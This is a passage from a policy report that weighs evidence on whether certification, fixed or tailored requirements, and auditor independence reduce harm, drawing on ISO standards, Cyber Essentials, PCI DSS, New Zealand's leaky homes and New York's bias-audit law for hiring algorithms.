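| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Certified firms had fewer minor and serious accidents, but neither difference was statistically significant. They had more fatal accidents, and that difference was significant. This does not show that the standard causes deaths, because Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues also found that certification was more common in sectors with more accidents, and the averages in the table pool sectors as different as building and finance.

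Both studies may be right about which firms seek certificates, even though they seem to disagree. Firms in dangerous industries may seek certification more often than firms in safe ones, while within each industry it is the safer workplaces that seek it. The American study compared similar workplaces over time, so it is better evidence of what certification causes. The Spanish figures are closer to what a buyer sees in a list of certified firms from many industries, and they show that a buyer can learn little about safety from such a list.

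### ISO 9001 and benefits to the firm

In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) followed nearly 1,000 companies in California and compared those that adopted ISO 9001, the quality standard, with a matched group that did not. Adopters were much less likely to go out of business. Among the surviving companies, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

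ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so a small effect on injuries is unsurprising. Still, a finding that "certification works" may mean only that it benefits the firm and its employees. The clearest gains here were in survival and growth, which a certificate can bring by helping the firm win customers. The maker of the CV tool could likewise use its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate to win contracts and do well by every business measure while its tool kept scoring men 5 points higher than women.

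### ISO 14001 and the environment

ISO 14001, the environmental standard, has produced the most mixed results. One of the best-known positive findings comes from Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005). They studied 3,709 US facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had certified by the end of 2001. They measured the share of months in 2000 and 2001 in which regulators listed each facility as breaking clean air rules.

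To deal with selection, Potoski and Prakash first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, using its size, emissions, past violations, inspections and neighbourhood. Facilities with middling compliance records were the most likely to certify, and those that had always obeyed the rules, or never had, were the least likely. Potoski and Prakash then adjusted for the factors that lead facilities to certify, and estimated that certification cut the time in violation by about 25 days a year.

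That figure is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 52 days. On simple averages, certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a difference of about four days a year. Most of the 25 days therefore comes from the statistical adjustment, which implies that facilities with hidden compliance problems were more likely to certify. The adjustment could be right, but it depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly. One is that a facility's emissions affect its legal record only by changing how likely it is to certify, although Potoski and Prakash report that their results do not depend on this assumption. The timing of certification is also measured imprecisely, because a facility that certified late in 2001 counts as certified for both years.

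Potoski and Prakash explain that US clean air rules mostly govern a plant's equipment, record-keeping and reporting, and seldom limit its emissions directly. A plant could therefore comply better with the law, for example by filing every form on time, without reducing its emissions.

Studies of pollution itself are less favourable, or favourable only for some firms. *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance* followed 116 Swedish manufacturers over 12 years, 66 with an environmental management system based on the standard and 50 without one. After accounting for improvements that firms had made before adopting the system, it found no statistically significant differences between certified and uncertified firms. With so few firms, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

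Nemati, Zheng and Hu examined toxic releases from US makers of transport equipment in *The ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance* (2019). They concluded that encouraging certification might be an effective government strategy for large firms. If size matters in the same way for AI, results from the bank would be a poor guide to how certification would affect a CV-tool company with eight employees.

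### Certificates without the practice behind them

Decoupling, a gap between an organisation's written system and its daily work, would explain much of this unevenness. Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified organisations in Canada and found that adoption tended to become ceremonial, meaning that it served to show outsiders that the organisation conformed. In most of the organisations, daily work remained partly separate from the written system, and employees generally knew only vaguely what the system required.

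Organisations that followed the standard rigorously often made real improvements, though mainly technical and administrative ones. Nine organisations are too few to establish how common ceremonial adoption is, but a close study of a few can show how it works, which a database of certificates cannot.

In a later American study, Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of facilities certified to ISO 14001 with that of uncertified facilities. They found no significant difference between the two groups as a whole. Certified facilities that had implemented the standard well did better than comparable uncertified facilities, but those that had implemented it poorly did not. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the poor implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining their systems.

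Uneven implementation could help explain a null result. If a third of certified firms follow a standard properly and cut their pollution by 15%, while the rest change nothing, the average fall is 5%, which a study of a hundred firms would probably miss. It would be very useful for a buyer to know which firms follow the standard properly, but both groups hold the same certificate.

A different kind of selection could also affect Aravind and Christmann's comparison. Facilities that carry out a standard thoroughly may have better managers, who would have cut pollution anyway. The comparison is good evidence that a certificate alone is not enough, but weaker evidence that a badly run facility would improve as much if somebody made it follow the standard properly.

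### The gap in the evidence on information security

There is little evidence on what ISO/IEC 27001, the standard closest to ISO/IEC 42001, achieves. Researchers have studied why firms adopt it and how it affects their finances more than whether certified firms suffer fewer security incidents. No study of ISO/IEC 27001 and breaches is as authoritative as the American study of workplace injuries.

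Security incidents are hard to study because firms can record only the ones they detect. Suppose a bank suffers 12 intrusions in the year before certification and detects 3. Its new management system improves both its defences and its monitoring, so the next year it suffers 10 and detects 9. Its security has improved, but its recorded incidents have tripled. Injuries such as broken arms don't raise this problem, because the worker notices them whether or not the employer has a management system.

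Certified firms may also be more attractive to attackers than uncertified ones. Companies often seek ISO/IEC 27001 certification because they handle valuable data for large customers, and criminals want the same data. A simple comparison of breach rates between certified and uncertified firms could therefore make a useful standard look harmful.

### When the law requires a plan

When certification is voluntary, certified firms may perform better only because better firms chose to be certified. Laws that require every firm in a group to plan avoid this problem. US environmental law had traditionally required firms to install certain equipment or stay within emission limits, and had mostly ignored how they managed their plants (Coglianese and Nash, 2006). In the 1990s, 14 states adopted laws on toxic chemicals that instead required plants to review their production processes and draw up goals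 and procedures for reducing risk, but let each plant decide what those goals and procedures would be.

*Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) used this variation between states to compare just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, measuring the quantity of toxic chemicals they released, their efforts to prevent pollution, and the number of chemicals they reported. Plants under the planning laws reduced their releases more than other plants and were more likely to change their processes to create less pollution. The rules therefore had a measurable benefit even though they specified neither the method nor the result.

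The planning laws applied to plants whether or not they were already well run, which makes this stronger evidence for management-based rules than most studies of certificates. But states chose whether to pass these laws, and a state that passes a planning law may also pass other environmental laws that can have their own effects. Ramirez Harrington (2013), in *Effectiveness of State Pollution Prevention Programs and Policies*, examined several kinds of state policy at plants owned by large listed companies and found that toxic waste legislation reduced releases. Separating the effect of one policy from the effects of others takes a lot of data and some strong assumptions.

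The other weak point is that plants report their own releases. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, another study of pollution prevention plans, points out that closer monitoring by regulators can raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well the regulators can verify the figures. A plant that starts measuring a leak it used to estimate will report more pollution, while one that expects nobody to check can report less without cutting its releases.

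The planning laws are compulsory, so they resemble the EU AI Act's duty to manage risks more than they resemble ISO/IEC 42001, which is voluntary. Bennear's findings suggest that such a duty can reduce harm even when the law lets the firm decide what its plan contains. They do not show that a voluntary certificate would have the same effect on firms that did not want to plan.

### Auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit

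Two firms can follow the same standard equally well and still get different audit reports, because auditors' incentives affect what they report. A company that wants an ISO certificate chooses and pays its certifier, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client to a more lenient competitor.

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested how much this matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported them to the regulator. The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 plants and changed the arrangement for about half of them, chosen at random:

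- The plants no longer chose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on a combined measure.

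Plants were assigned to the new arrangement at random, so better-run plants could not select themselves into it. This makes the trial more convincing than any of the certification studies. Both groups had similar plants, the same legal limits and auditors from the same profession, so honest auditing was enough to change how much the plants polluted.

The trial tested the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. It also took place where false reporting was common and a regulator could punish plants that failed. Accredited certifiers of AI management systems work under independence rules that Gujarat's auditors did not have, and nobody has shown that these certifiers falsify reports on a similar scale. But those rules still let clients choose and pay their certifiers, which the trial stopped plants from doing with their auditors.

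Evidence from many more countries supports the same conclusion. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply international brands, in which auditors checked working conditions against codes of conduct. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier rather than the buyer paid for the audit, when an auditor on the team had visited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

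These are correlations. A supplier that pays for its own audit may already be confident in its factory's conditions, and a returning auditor may find fewer problems because the factory fixed them after the last visit. But factory conditions alone do not easily explain the results for training and all-male teams, so an audit report's findings depend at least partly on who wrote it.

These findings suggest some fairly cheap precautions for the CV tool. A certifier could rotate its auditors and train them to recognise weak bias tests. The bank could choose and pay its own auditor to check the maker, which would be a second-party audit. The shop could not afford that, so it depends on the certification that the maker pays for.

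An accreditation body could go further and copy Gujarat's repeat measurements. It might pick one certified maker in twenty, rerun the maker's bias test and compare the result with what the auditor accepted. This requires the maker to have recorded a test that someone else can repeat. Gujarat's technicians could put a probe in a chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit, but a second auditor has nothing to measure if a maker has written only that it "considers fairness throughout development". Minimum requirements for test records would therefore help to keep auditors honest, even in a standard that lets each organisation choose its own limits.

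### Why the results may not carry over to AI

The studies suggest that a common management process can reduce harm. The effect on workplace injuries was substantial and appeared in compulsory government data, and the planning laws reduced toxic releases. It is much harder to say how often such processes reduce harm, because the benefit seems to depend on how seriously each firm takes the process and how honestly auditors report on it.

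Studies of certification are weaker evidence about selectable controls than about the management process. ISO 9001, ISO 14001 and OHSAS 18001 have no reference list of controls and no statement of applicability, so research on them tests only the process. ISO/IEC 27001 has both, but it has the least evidence on outcomes. None of the studies compares certified firms with firms that had to meet a fixed list of safeguards instead. A 20% fall in injuries shows that the process did better than whatever similar uncertified workplaces were doing, but a good fixed minimum might have done better still.

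The type of harm may matter as much as the design of the standard. An employer pays for an injury through lost work, insurance and perhaps a lawsuit, so the management system helps it solve a problem it already has. When the CV tool marks a woman down, she bears most of the harm, and the maker may never hear about it. A system that helps managers pursue their own aims will do less for her unless the law or a customer gives them a reason to prevent that harm. Similarly, Potoski and Prakash do not claim that ISO 14001 would still work if mandatory regulation were weaker.

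Safety managers also know a good deal about what causes injuries. They can learn from decades of factory accidents, and a guard on a saw will work the same way next year. The CV tool's maker has less experience to draw on, and a correction that worked on the old language model can fail on a new one. A management process should catch such failures, but the older studies did not test management processes under comparable conditions.

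Even if certification reduced the gap between men's and women's scores by 20%, as much as it reduced injuries, a 5-point gap would fall only to 4 points, which is still above Maker A's limit of 3.

To find out whether anything like this happens, researchers would have to run the same set of test CVs through many makers' tools before and after certification, and through similar tools whose makers were never certified. Hardly anyone collects such data. The American study of injuries was possible because a government agency had been asking workplaces the same questions for two decades. No agency collects score gaps from recruitment software in that way, and makers that have never measured the gap could not report it to one.

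## What fixed and tailored requirements have achieved in cybersecurity and building

In cybersecurity, thousands of organisations have for years followed fixed lists of safeguards, which the studies of ISO certification did not test. US federal agencies have instead tailored their controls to each system. In building regulation, New Zealand replaced detailed construction rules with required results. Researchers measured adoption in some of these cases and implementation or harm in others, so the figures cannot be ranked against each other.

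### Cyber Essentials: the same five controls for everyone

Cyber Essentials is a UK government certification scheme, launched in 2014, that aims to stop common attacks from the internet. It has five controls:

- Firewalls let through only the network traffic the organisation needs.
- Secure configuration means changing default passwords and switching off unneeded services.
- User access control gives each authorised person an account that reaches only what their job requires.
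- Malware protection stops known malicious programs from running.
- Security update management means installing available fixes for known flaws.

Cyber Essentials requires the same five technical controls of a shop and a bank. For the basic certificate, the organisation assesses itself, a board member signs the answers and a certifier reviews them. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the certifier also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Both certificates last a year.

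About 31,300 organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in early 2024, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. The UK science and technology department's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) reports that coverage was 31% among large private businesses but only 0.2% among those with fewer than ten staff. The most common main reason surveyed users gave for first certifying was that a government contract required it (35%). A short, fixed list of requirements has therefore not been enough to attract the smallest firms, and buyers' demands explain adoption better than the scheme's design does.

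### How much the five controls could stop

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined how well the controls would protect four small British firms: a finance company, a specialist scientific firm, a web developer and a hotel business. The researchers drew 200 software vulnerabilities at random from a public database of 10,488. They then reviewed each firm's network and settings and interviewed staff instead of simulating attacks, which might have disrupted the business.

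Of the 200 vulnerabilities, 137 applied to at least one firm. The five controls would fully mitigate 95 of these (69%), partly mitigate 40 (29%) and leave 2 unmitigated. For 38 of the 40 partly mitigated vulnerabilities, the firm would depend on a supplier to release a fix.

These are shares of vulnerabilities, not attacks, and criminals may use one flaw thousands of times and ignore another. The study also left out phishing and insiders, and assumed firms carry out the controls almost perfectly. The four firms resembled a wider group of 20 the researchers surveyed, but four is too few to represent small businesses in general.

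DSIT quotes a much higher figure, 99%, from an earlier report on the same work. That figure probably counts partial mitigation as success, since 135 of 137 is 98.5%, which rounds to 99%. Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) write in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* that the earlier report found 131 of 200 vulnerabilities, or about 66%, were completely mitigated.

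Badva and colleagues studied confidential reports from a security company on 50 real breaches, 45 of which had enough detail to use. They drew each breach as a tree of events leading to the damage and marked where a control could have stopped the attack. At the earliest step, the five controls alone would have stopped 25 of the 45 attacks. Another 19 needed a combination of these and other controls, and one needed only other controls. Over the whole first phase of the attack, the five controls were enough in only 17 cases.

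The missing controls included staff training, monitoring and backups. Ransomware locks an organisation's files and demands payment to unlock them. Backups matter most against these attacks because they let the victim recover after prevention has failed. Cyber Essentials concentrates on prevention, so an organisation can meet all its requirements and still have no backup of its data.

This sample also has a selection problem, because it contains only successful attacks on clients of one security company. Attacks that a firewall blocked never became incident reports, so the figure of 25 out of 45 does not measure the share of all attacks that the controls stop. The researchers also judged in hindsight where each control would have worked.

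### Fewer insurance claims, and who buys the certificate

The evidence on harm comes from insurers. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Annual Review 2022* (2022) reported that small and medium-sized firms with Cyber Essentials certification were 60% less likely to need to claim on cyber insurance. According to DSIT, the following year's review put the reduction at 80%, compared with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. In the UK government speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, in October 2024, a minister cited a figure of 92% as proof that the scheme works.

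The comparison does not prove that, because it does not correct for selection. As with the ISO certificates, the organisations that certified may have been safer to begin with.

DSIT's survey suggests that this problem is real. Its contractor questioned 606 current and former users and 516 organisations that had never certified. Users rated how fully they would have carried out each control without the scheme, on a scale from 1 to 10. The average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2, though DSIT warns that users may have been overconfident. One large company, however, told interviewers that it had noticed 500 to 600 computers near the end of their working life only because of Cyber Essentials.

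The survey has the same weakness as the insurance figures. Certifiers passed the questionnaire to their own customers, and the evaluators could not match the two groups in detail. Most users (82%) were confident that the controls had improved their protection, but that is only their opinion. Counting attacks would not have shown whether the controls worked either. In earlier research that DSIT cites, 50% of users said attackers had targeted them in the past year, compared with 24% of organisations that had never certified, perhaps because users were better at noticing attacks.

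NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describes a large wealth management company that asked all of its more than 2,800 partner firms to certify to Cyber Essentials Plus, and reports about 80% fewer security incidents. This case reduces the selection problem because the company asked every partner firm, not just the careful ones. But there was no comparison group, and the company may have tightened security in other ways at the same time.

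Certification does not guarantee protection. *Mind the Security Gap* notes high-profile compromises at organisations that held the certificate. Still, the technical studies show how the controls would block common attacks, and the insurance figures also suggest that they help. The controls on the fixed list probably explain some of the fall in claims, though nobody has separated their effect from the effect of which kinds of firm certify.

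### Payment cards: few firms keep every control in place

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a longer fixed minimum, with 12 main requirements, each with many detailed controls. It covers organisations that handle card data, so it would apply to the shop's card terminal but not its CV tool. The PCI Security Standards Council writes the standard but does not enforce it, as its technology chief explained in PCI SSC's *Council CTO on Verizon's 2018 Payment Security Report* (2018). Card companies and merchants' banks manage compliance.

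Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* measures how well organisations keep the controls in place between annual assessments, using interim checks some months before the annual one. Nearly all the organisations had passed an earlier annual assessment. The share with every applicable control in place at the interim check was 55.4% in 2016, 27.9% in 2019, 43.4% in 2020 and 14.3% in 2023.

The 2023 figure makes compliance look worse than it was, because one missing control is enough to fail. On average, 4.5% of controls were missing that year, compared with 5.8% in 2016, when full compliance was at its highest. If a firm needed 200 controls and each had an independent 99% chance of being in place, it would have all 200 about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). The full-compliance rate is therefore a poor measure of how much protection is missing, although attackers may need only one gap.

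The trend is also uncertain because the samples appear to be small and their make-up changes from year to year. Verizon's 2023 figures for full compliance, overall and for each of the 12 main requirements, are consistent with a sample of 63 organisations, in which case 14.3% would be nine organisations. The 2022 figures are consistent with a sample of 34. A random sample of 63 would give a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 25%, but this sample was not random. *The State of PCI DSS Compliance* (Verizon, 2022) attributes the 2020 improvement partly to a larger share of data from Asia and the Pacific, where compliance was much higher. Verizon thinks preparation for a new edition of the standard contributed to the fall in 2023.

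In 2023, 90.5% of organisations fully met the requirement to encrypt card data sent over public networks, but only 47.6% fully met the requirement to test security regularly. Security testing has ranked at or near the bottom for compliance for a decade. Encryption mostly keeps working once it is set up, whereas staff have to remember to run each test. A rule that the maker of the CV tool test each release for bias is more like the security testing requirement, so it would probably need more frequent checks than a ban on shared passwords.

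These figures measure implementation, and there is little evidence on harm. Verizon's *80 Percent of Businesses Fail Interim PCI Compliance Assessment* reports that none of the breached companies Verizon had studied was fully compliant at the time of the breach. But if four in five companies are non-compliant anyway, five breached companies in a row would all be non-compliant about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33), even if the standard were useless. Investigators also have good reason to look for a missing control after a breach.

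The pattern suggests weak enforcement between assessments more than a flaw in fixed requirements, because the same organisations had met the same rules when they needed to pass an annual assessment. The length of the list also makes compliance harder to maintain, since hundreds of controls are harder to keep track of than five.

### The customized approach: a fixed objective with a different control

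Version 4.0 of PCI DSS, which replaced the previous edition in March 2024, added some room for tailoring. An organisation can follow the "defined approach" and carry out a requirement as written, or use the new "customized approach" and design a different control that meets the requirement's stated objective.

The organisation has to document its control, test it and analyse the risk. According to PCI SSC's *PCI DSS v4.0 Roles and Responsibilities for the Customized Approach*, the analysis must show that the control protects at least as well as the defined requirement would. An assessor who helped design the control may not assess it.

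The customized approach is for organisations that could meet a requirement but prefer another method. Those that cannot meet it because of a genuine technical or business constraint can use an older option, the compensating control. PCI SSC considers the customized approach suitable only for organisations with dedicated risk management and the skill to design and maintain their own controls. A large bank might qualify, but the shop would be better off following the requirements as written.

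A standard for the CV tool could copy this arrangement by prescribing a bias test before every release, but letting a maker substitute continuous monitoring if the maker proves that it finds problems at least as reliably. PCI DSS requires proof that a replacement control protects equally well, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 requires only a reason for leaving a control out. Verizon's figures all come from earlier editions of PCI DSS, so they cannot show whether customized controls work as well as the ones they replace.

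### Connected devices: before and after a legal minimum

Under ETSI's standard for household devices such as door locks and baby monitors, manufacturers should publish a way for researchers to report security flaws. A British code of practice included the same provision in 2018. Both were voluntary, but since 29 April 2024 UK law has required manufacturers to publish a way to report flaws in most consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network. The law also bans shared default passwords and requires manufacturers to state how long they will supply security updates. The product safety regulator can impose fines of up to £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

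The consultancy Copper Horse checks several hundred manufacturers' websites each year for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body. About one manufacturer in ten had a public reporting route in 2018, and about a quarter did in 2022 and 2023. In 2024, the year the law took effect, the share rose to a little over a third.

Enforcement explains this jump better than the type of requirement, because manufacturers had received much the same request for years before it became law. The law is unlikely to be the only cause, since adoption was already growing and the EU was preparing similar rules. There is also no comparison group to show what would have happened without the law. The survey covers manufacturers worldwide, some of which may not sell in Britain, so it understates compliance among those the law applies to.

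The survey measures how many manufacturers publish a policy, not whether anybody reads the reports or fixes the flaws. Even so, most manufacturers lacked a web page that takes little work to write, and a regulator can check for one in minutes.

### Federal agencies that tailor NIST's baselines

US federal agencies start from a NIST baseline and adjust it to each system, and an official accepts the remaining risk. Every year, each agency's inspector general, an independent watchdog within the agency, evaluates its security programme. The inspectors rate programmes on five levels of maturity, from improvised to optimised, and normally call a programme effective if it reaches the fourth.

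The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in January 2022 that inspectors had found effective programmes at only 7 of the 23 large civilian agencies for the 2020 fiscal year. This figure measures implementation rather than breaches, and it cannot be compared with Verizon's 14.3%, since an agency can have an effective programme with some controls missing. GAO also found the ratings imprecise and recommended clearer guidance so that inspectors at different agencies would rate programmes consistently.

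Agencies may get low ratings because they tailor controls badly or because they do not carry out the controls they have kept. The best-known failure suggests the second explanation. In November 2014, the inspector general of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, reported that 11 of its 47 major systems were running without a valid authorisation. None of its major applications required staff to log in with their government smart cards. The following year, the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

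NIST's baseline already included a second login factor, and a separate government policy required the smart cards. The agency had not used tailoring to remove either requirement. Its inspector had recommended that it consider shutting down the unauthorised systems, but an inspector can only recommend, and the agency kept them running. A shop's bank can penalise it for ignoring PCI DSS, but it is much harder for the government to stop paying pensions or checking job applicants because an agency's security is poor.

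The type of requirement may also contribute to the problem. An agency that has to document decisions on 287 controls for a moderate-impact system can spend its effort on paperwork and fall behind on replacing old computers and installing updates. Nobody can say how much of the problem this explains, because there is no comparison group of similar agencies that follow a short fixed list.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

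Until the early 1990s, New Zealand's councils regulated building largely through detailed local rules. The Building Act 1991 replaced these with a national code that specified the results buildings had to achieve. For example, outside walls had to keep out water that could cause damage, and the main structure had to last at least 50 years. Builders could follow a published solution or persuade the council, or a private certifier, that another method would work.

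The required result was therefore a fixed minimum, and the method depended on the building. Supporters expected this to lower costs and let in new materials. By the late 1990s, water was getting into many new houses and rotting their frames. A government-appointed review in 2002 called it a systemic failure. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, with a range of 22,000 to 89,000, and put the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. These figures measure harm, but the range is wide because damage hidden inside walls was hard to count.

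The political scientist Peter May, who studied the case in 2003, blamed a lack of accountability. Council officials and certifiers had to judge whether unfamiliar walls would stay dry for decades, and many lacked the expertise or evidence to do so. Private certifiers also competed for builders' business, so they had the same reason to be lenient as auditors whose clients choose and pay them.

There are several rival explanations for the rot. Houses with flat roofs, complicated shapes and no eaves were fashionable, so more rain reached the walls. Builders fixed sheets of cladding directly to the frame, leaving no gap for water to drain. Fewer workers had completed apprenticeships. From the mid-1990s, the published standards also allowed untreated pine in wall frames, and it rotted quickly once wet. Because that last mistake was in the detailed specifications, builders could follow them exactly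 and still produce a house that rotted.

Thousands of flats around Vancouver, Canada, also leaked in the 1980s and 1990s, under a more prescriptive code than New Zealand's. Many had similar styles and cladding. This kind of failure can therefore happen without performance-based rules. Weak inspection and missing expertise explain New Zealand's crisis better than the type of requirement alone, but the open wording of its requirements made that expertise much more important.

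The government's later reforms changed both. It ended private certification, introduced licences for builders, brought back treated timber and published much more detailed solutions for walls. Under one of these solutions, a designer scores a house on features such as wind exposure, height and eaves width, and the score helps determine whether the wall needs a drained cavity. The requirement still varies with the building, but experts have worked out beforehand how. Because the reforms came close together, researchers cannot tell from later houses which one helped most.

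### Requirement or enforcement?

| Case | Type of requirement | What was measured | Result | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Essentials | Five fixed controls | Harm, through insurance claims | 60% to 92% fewer claims, without correction for selection | Partly the controls, partly which firms certify |
| PCI DSS | Long fixed list, with a customized option since version 4.0 | Implementation between annual assessments | 14.3% had every control in 2023, with 4.5% of controls missing | Enforcement |
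| Connected devices | Fixed disclosure | Adoption | From about a quarter of makers to over a third when the law began | Enforcement |
| US federal agencies | Tailored baseline | Implementation | 7 of 23 programmes effective in 2020 | Enforcement |
| New Zealand homes | Fixed result, open method | Harm | About 42,000 leaking homes | Inspection and expertise, made more important by open wording |

Enforcement is the better explanation in most of these cases, but the way a committee words a requirement affects how easily it can be enforced. A regulator with a small staff can check a thousand websites for a reporting address. To judge a thousand unusual walls, it needs engineers, test results and time, and without these it has to accept the builder's own judgement. A government that wants tailored requirements therefore has to pay for more expert enforcement than one that sets a short fixed list.

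The closest evidence to a direct comparison is a small result in DSIT's survey. The survey included 53 organisations that held ISO/IEC 27001, which lets each organisation justify its own selection of controls, but did not hold Cyber Essentials. Of these, 42%, or about 22 organisations, said they met only some of the five controls that Cyber Essentials requires. Some may have had good reasons for omitting controls, or a certificate that covered only one department, and others may have misunderstood the question. But if even half of them had real gaps, about one in five of the 53 lacked basic protection that Cyber Essentials requires even of small businesses.

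## How far organisations have complied with AI-specific rules

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring algorithms. The law covers many tools that score or rank job applicants, and most of its requirements are fixed. Researchers have counted the employers that published an audit and examined what the audits contain. The EU AI Act leaves the maker of the same tool far more to decide. Its rules for recruitment do not apply until December 2027, so the evidence on compliance with them comes from companies preparing for them.

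### What Local Law 144 requires

Under the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants for jobs in the city has three main duties:

- An independent auditor must have checked the tool for bias within the past year.
- The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before it uses the tool.
- The employer must tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days beforehand, and state which qualifications and characteristics it assesses.

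The notice must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The duties fall on employers, although most rent their tools from a supplier. Several employers can rely on the same audit of a tool if each gives the auditor its own data or has never used the tool.

Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). It adds that the text does not make clear whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per job advertisement.

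### The impact ratio has no pass mark

Under the city's 2023 rules, an auditor works out the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest share for any group. If the CV tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the impact ratio for women is 30/40 = 0.75. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of sex and race.

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb used by US federal agencies, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that Local Law 144 has no such threshold. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.25, can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it may be breaking other laws against discrimination. The city therefore requires a set process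 and a disclosure but does not specify what result is acceptable.

The rules illustrate the calculation with an invented résumé-screening tool and 2,571 applicants. The tool selects 48% of men and 47% of women, a ratio of 0.98. But it selects only 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, a ratio of 0.79 compared with white men. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90.

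Because small groups produce unstable figures, auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they justify this and still publish the group's numbers. This fixed percentage suits some audits better than others. In a set of 2,571 applicants, it lets auditors leave out groups of up to 51 people, but in a set of 100,000 they could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough for a reliable ratio. Wright and colleagues found that published audits omitted 20% of their ratios under this rule, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

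For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This comparison can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to the bank, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The ratio for women is 48/52, or 0.92. If the bank interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, it selects women at a third of the rate for men, but the auditor could still report 0.92.

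### The employer decides whether the law applies

New York City's law covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law could therefore cover a CV tool at a hospital in the city but not the same tool at a bank or a shop there, depending on how each employer uses it.

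| Customer | How it uses the score | Does the law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Rejects low-ranked applicants without reading their CVs | Yes |
| Hospital | Gives the score and a recruiter's assessment equal weight | Probably not |
| Shop | Reads all twelve CVs and uses the ranking as a minor aid | Probably not |

What the audit duty requires is fixed, but whether an employer has that duty depends on context. There is a reasonable case for this, since a score that nobody relies on does little harm and auditing it would waste money. But only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give the score, and it saves the cost of an audit if it decides that the weight is small.

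The city could have based the test on what the software does and required an audit of any tool that ranks applicants. This would have covered the shop, but the maker could have arranged one audit for all its small customers. An applicant would have needed to know only that the employer used a ranking tool, not how its recruiters decided.

### 18 audit reports from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues tested compliance about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 students to search employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and 11 employers had published both.

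These figures do not prove widespread disobedience. An employer may have published no audit because it does not use a hiring algorithm, or because it has decided that the law does not cover its algorithm. It may also be waiting for an auditor, hiding a bad result or breaking the law without knowing it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

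The compliance rate depends almost entirely on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which nobody knows. The 18 audits found would mean 18% compliance with the publication duty if 100 employers used such a tool, and 90% if only 20 did. Some of the 18 may also come from employers that did not need to publish an audit. One employer posted its audit below a long disclaimer arguing that its tool was not covered.

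The sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops and warehouses. The students could not see notices that employers emailed after somebody applied.

A manufacturer that sells connected devices in Britain without a web page for reporting security flaws is very probably breaking the country's law on such devices. It is harder to tell whether a New York employer with no audit on its website is breaking the law, because an inspector must first find out how the company hires people.

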